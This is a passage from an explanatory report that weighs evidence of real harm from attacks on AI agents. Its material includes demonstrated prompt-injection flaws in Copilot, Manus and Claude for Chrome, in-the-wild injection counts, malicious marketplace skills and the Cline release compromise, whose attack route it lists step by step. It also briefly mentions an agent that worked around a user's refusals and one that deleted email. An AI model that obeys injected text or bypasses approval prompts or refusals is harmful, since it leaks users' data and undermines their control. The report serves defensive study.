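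A stated limit protects people only if software enforces it by blocking actions, and most users need help setting this up. They would have to know which tools can send data, how much a Python rule allows and whether a server's login works properly. They also have to specify how far a refusal extends. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while it was fixing a fault. Eventually it stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with his refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users rule out an entire approach as well as a single action.

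There is little evidence for giving people a long series of technical prompts, or for expecting them to notice when an agent's report is false. There is better evidence for using a few prompts about serious and unusual actions, with the consequence stated in plain words. This is roughly what many developers want. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% said they would like the agent to stop before it changes critical or security-sensitive code. The employee in the supplier example could require her approval before any contract goes to a new address, and she could probably answer that prompt well if it appeared twice a month. Her company or the agent's developer would have to make sure the rule covers every tool that can send a file.

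## How much harm has been done outside tests?

A volunteer who approves a dangerous command in a study loses nothing. In real life, the harm from such mistakes depends on how often attackers try and what they get when they succeed. News coverage often mixes four kinds of evidence: flaws that researchers demonstrated, attack text that somebody found outside tests, attacks on real targets, and confirmed losses. Of these, only a confirmed loss proves that a theft happened, though a demonstration proves that one was possible.

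### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, became public in June 2025 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to the blog Hive Security, the attacker only had to send an email, and the recipient didn't have to open it. Copilot read it while summarising the mailbox, and forty seconds later files from OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams had gone to the attacker's server. Copilot had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, since it read strangers' mail, could open the company's files and could send data out. Hive Security calls EchoLeak the first attack of its kind demonstrated on an AI product in real use. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

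TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a weakness that Salt Labs found in Manus, an agent that can connect to Gmail and run code on a server. The researchers first hid a plain instruction in an email. Manus began to follow it, but a safety mechanism stopped the action and told the user. When the researchers disguised the instruction in an unusual encoding, Manus ran their code while decoding it and warned the user only afterwards. The code was a harmless test, and Salt Labs reports that the attack no longer works.

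Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks. In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security reported that the extension never checked whether the click was real (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). A second extension could fake a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, without any hidden text. The second extension must already be able to run a script on claude.ai (The Hacker News, 2026). In the default mode, the user still had to approve the forged task. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran silently, and Manifold rated that case critical.

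This was the second such flaw in a few months. Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data* covers the first, which Anthropic patched on 6 May. The researchers who found it got around the new permission windows by forcing the extension into "Act without asking" mode. Anthropic also limited other extensions to a fixed list of tasks, but Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) notes that any extension could still request those tasks. Manifold reported this remaining gap on 21 May, and it was still open eight versions later, according to IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026). So for a user in the default mode, the main protection was an approval prompt, which many people click through.

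Another experiment tested agents at work inside real companies. Many websites now publish files called llms.txt to help agents read the site. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers checked 8,265 such files on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 of the domains, the files pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of these names and published harmless packages under them that sent back a report when installed. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The agents had permission to install software and treated the documentation as instructions. A criminal could have registered the same names. Because the agents were working in real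 companies, this is better evidence about real deployments than a test in a simulated office.

### Attack text on the open web

In April 2026, Google published a study that searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

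Many of the real injections were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, or attempts to promote a business. A few tried to steal data or delete the reader's files. Google found little sophistication in these and judged that attackers had not yet used published research at scale. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers. The archive also leaves out most social media. Google has a stake in the subject because its own models read such pages, and the post ends by describing its defences.

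For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. They reviewed the matches by hand, in groups when many were alike, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample.

Website operators had written 80.6% of these injections themselves. In a larger set that included two other sources, about 4,000 of 15,387 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and about 3,000 were meant to expose automated visitors. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. The researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing injections. The models complied at most 8% of the time when they received plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the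 time when the page's structure was preserved. The models only wrote summaries, so these rates don't show how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action.

Both searches looked for known phrases, so they would miss a false refund amount or a command split into harmless fragments. The crude phrases they do find are the ones that models have learned to resist. The counts are therefore a poor estimate of the number of dangerous pages.

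Some of the text clearly has a criminal purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes examples that the security vendor Forcepoint found on live websites. One gives an agent complete instructions for making a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another tries to make a coding agent delete files. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought the reuse of templates across sites suggested organised tooling. These findings don't show whether any agent obeyed the instructions.

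### Malicious skills

Attackers also publish malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for these add-ons. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* describes a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" that somebody had artificially pushed to the top of the marketplace. Cisco's security team found that it used prompt injection to get past safety checks and sent the user's data to an outside server. A skill can use whatever access the agent has, and TechRadar says OpenClaw had no effective sandbox to contain one. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported more cases in June, including two programs that steal information from Macs.

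Estimates of how common such skills are differ by a factor of about 40. The news aggregator gentic.news reports Koi Security's count, Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports ESET's, and another estimate comes from the security vendor Straiker.

| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, January 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills (341) | 11.9% |
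| Straiker | A sample from ClawHub | Malicious or dangerously ambiguous skills | About 5% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | 900,000 in public repositories | Skills blocked as malicious (over 3,000) | About 0.3% |

One campaign explains most of the difference. It accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills that Koi found, and the other six are about 0.2% of Koi's sample, close to ESET's figure. A single group can thus turn a fairly clean marketplace into a badly infected one. ESET's count of malicious skills rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 in six months, but part of that rise may be due to growth in the total number of skills. Cisco's audit of 31,000 skills found at least one vulnerability in 26% of them, but a vulnerability can be an honest mistake, so that figure doesn't belong in the table.

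Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including ordinary software packages, MCP servers and skills. Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the flagged MCP servers and 26% of the flagged skills, and 44% of the flagged skills contained instructions to send data out. These percentages cover only the components that Ox had already flagged as suspicious. If Ox had flagged 1% of all skills, for example, about one skill in 400 would have contained prompt injection or tool poisoning. Without the number of flagged components, the scan shows what kinds of attack suspicious add-ons contain but not how many add-ons are dangerous.

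OX also found that 67% of the MCP servers ran on their publishers' own machines, where customers can't check the code, and it reports that nine of eleven MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review. OX Security sells protection for software supply chains, and ESET, Koi and Straiker sell security products too. This gives them a commercial reason to look for threats and publicise them, but the skills they found are still real.

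None of these counts measures how many people installed a malicious skill. Straiker claims that skills on ClawHub drained cryptocurrency wallets, and that agents helped by promoting the skills to other agents on the social network Moltbook. To confirm the losses, an outsider would need to know which wallets were drained, when, and how much was taken.

### Criminals' tools and attempted attacks

Criminals have begun to sell tools for prompt injection attacks on AI agents. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) describes tools that the security company Proofpoint had seen on closed forums by July 2026. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month, and the tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. One PDF that criminals were testing contained instructions for an agent to drop its task and send spreadsheets to an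 outside address. Proofpoint couldn't say how reliably agents would obey such instructions.

Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron told Tarre that the "vast majority" of reporting on these attacks had come from research and speculation instead of observed exploitation. Proofpoint sells protection against them, which makes its caution more credible. Underhill (2026) also notes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation. Proofpoint does cite one earlier attempt, discovered by Unit 42, in which a scam page contained hidden prompts meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it.

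Criminals' interest in AI agents is growing. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February through August 2026. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. These figures measure discussion, not the number of attacks. Bitsight attributes part of the fall in ransomware mentions to police action and to criminals moving to closed channels.

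At least two groups have attempted attacks rather than only discussing them. The AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found on a customer's computer was a real attack on a coding agent. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the company stopped it before it did meaningful damage.

In the other case, websites try to make agents pay. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found a page posing as the download site for a programming library. Hidden text on the page told agents to pay a "license fee" of a few dollars in cryptocurrency. Zscaler gave an agent a browser and a payment tool in a sandbox and ran it with 26 models, four of which paid. The attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount on the page. Those payments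 might have come from one of the attacker's other sites, from people, or from something unrelated, so it isn't certain that any agent outside the test was tricked into paying.

### Confirmed losses

The attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, is a well-documented case in which an injection probably led to real damage. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) describes how Cline's developers had set up Claude to sort the bug reports that anyone could post on GitHub. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that this gave strangers a route to Cline's releases:

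1. An attacker posts a bug report with an instruction in its title.
2. Claude reads the title and runs the attacker's code, because its settings allow it to run commands.
3. The code plants files in a storage area that Cline's nightly release process also uses.
4. The release process loads those files at night and gives away the secret token for publishing new versions.

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. The Hacker News reports that the attacker followed Khan's route, but the Cline advisory it quotes mentions only the stolen token, so the injection is less certain than the token theft. Researchers judged the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its Gateway. The same route could have done far more harm if the attacker had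 installed a password stealer instead. Cline could have blocked that route by not letting an agent that reads strangers' text run commands, or by keeping its release process out of that agent's reach.

Attackers and careless operators have also done damage without manipulating any model. The sources for the table are SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*, *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), and TechRadar's list of OpenClaw risks.

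| Case in 2026 | Route and fault | Access at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS plug-in for OpenClaw | Someone published malicious versions, apparently through a hijacked account | Login keys on the computer, and the user's prompts | Users had to treat affected machines as compromised |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | A tampered copy replaced the real one for about 11 hours | Windows and macOS computers of people who installed it | Those people may have received a backdoor |
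| Theft of an OpenClaw configuration file | Ordinary malware on the owner's computer copied it | Keys and tokens for every connected service | The thief got the file |
| Moltbook | The operator misconfigured a database | Agents' keys and users' private messages | The data lay open to the internet |

Moltbook is the largest of these by number of records. Four days after its launch, anyone could reach its whole database, including 1.5 million API keys for agents, more than 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. If each address belongs to one person, there were about 43 keys per person, so the leak affected far fewer than 1.5 million people. An attacker with a key could have posed as the agent without writing an injection. But the exposure doesn't prove that anyone stole the data, and TechRadar doesn't report that anyone misused it.

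People do buy stolen keys. Help Net Security describes a hacking tool for sale that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight couldn't verify this.

A model that resisted every injection would not have prevented any of the four cases in the table, so checking where add-ons come from and keeping keys out of reach may matter as much for owners today as which model they choose. Cases where an agent overstepped without any attacker, such as the deletion of Summer Yue's email, aren't evidence about manipulation.

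### Why the record may be too low or too high

The record probably misses many thefts, because the victim of an attack like EchoLeak would see nothing unusual and the agent's logs can look normal. If investigators can't see which text the agent had read beforehand, they may blame a mistake by the employee or the model. A company that discovers the cause may choose not to disclose it.

Cline's case came to light partly because the bad version was on a public registry, where outsiders could examine it. The MemOS and Cursor cases became public for the same reason. Outsiders can't examine private mailboxes this way, so the record may contain many attacks on coding tools mainly because those attacks are easier to see.

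People notice missing money more easily than copied data. TechRadar's article on Manus cites a Menlo survey in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts. If attackers were regularly using prompt injection to empty the financial accounts, banks would probably have heard many complaints. The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent large thefts of money, but weak evidence against theft of contracts or messages.

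The record also makes the danger look larger in some ways. Most of the published cases come from companies that sell protection, and a demonstration brings them attention whether or not criminals ever use the method. Several outlets then cover the same finding. In its headline about the planted AGENTS.md file, TechRadar described agents running dangerous malware, although most of the alarming results came from Forever Security's own tests. Counts of injections also include those by website owners who only want AI systems to leave their pages alone.

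Addison (2026), who works for the security company Darktrace, wrote in May that there were still very few confirmed cases of harm. That fits the public record, which suggests that manipulation is more than an academic problem but doesn't show that agents are already leaking data on a large scale.

### What kind of reporting would settle the matter

A useful incident report would include the product and version, the text that started the attack, the agent's access and settings at the time, and any approval a person gave. It would also cover what left the system, what changed, and what harm resulted. An investigator can establish most of this only if the agent's logs link each action to the text the agent had read before it.

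Reports of single incidents can't show how common attacks are. Companies that run large numbers of agents could publish how many sessions they examined, how many contained an attack, how often the agent complied, and how many users suffered a loss. They would have to include attacks they discovered late, and an outside auditor should check the figures, since developers have an obvious reason to keep them low. Makers of security products could publish how many components they scanned, how many they flagged, and how many customers had installed each component.

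Decoys could help find attacks that would otherwise go unnoticed. Researchers could give agents mailboxes, documents and credentials that look valuable but belong to no one, then let the agents read ordinary mail and websites for several months. Any use of a decoy credential would reveal a theft, even if the agent had reported no problems. With enough decoys in different settings, researchers could estimate how often attacks succeed outside tests, which neither a count of malicious pages nor a benchmark can show.
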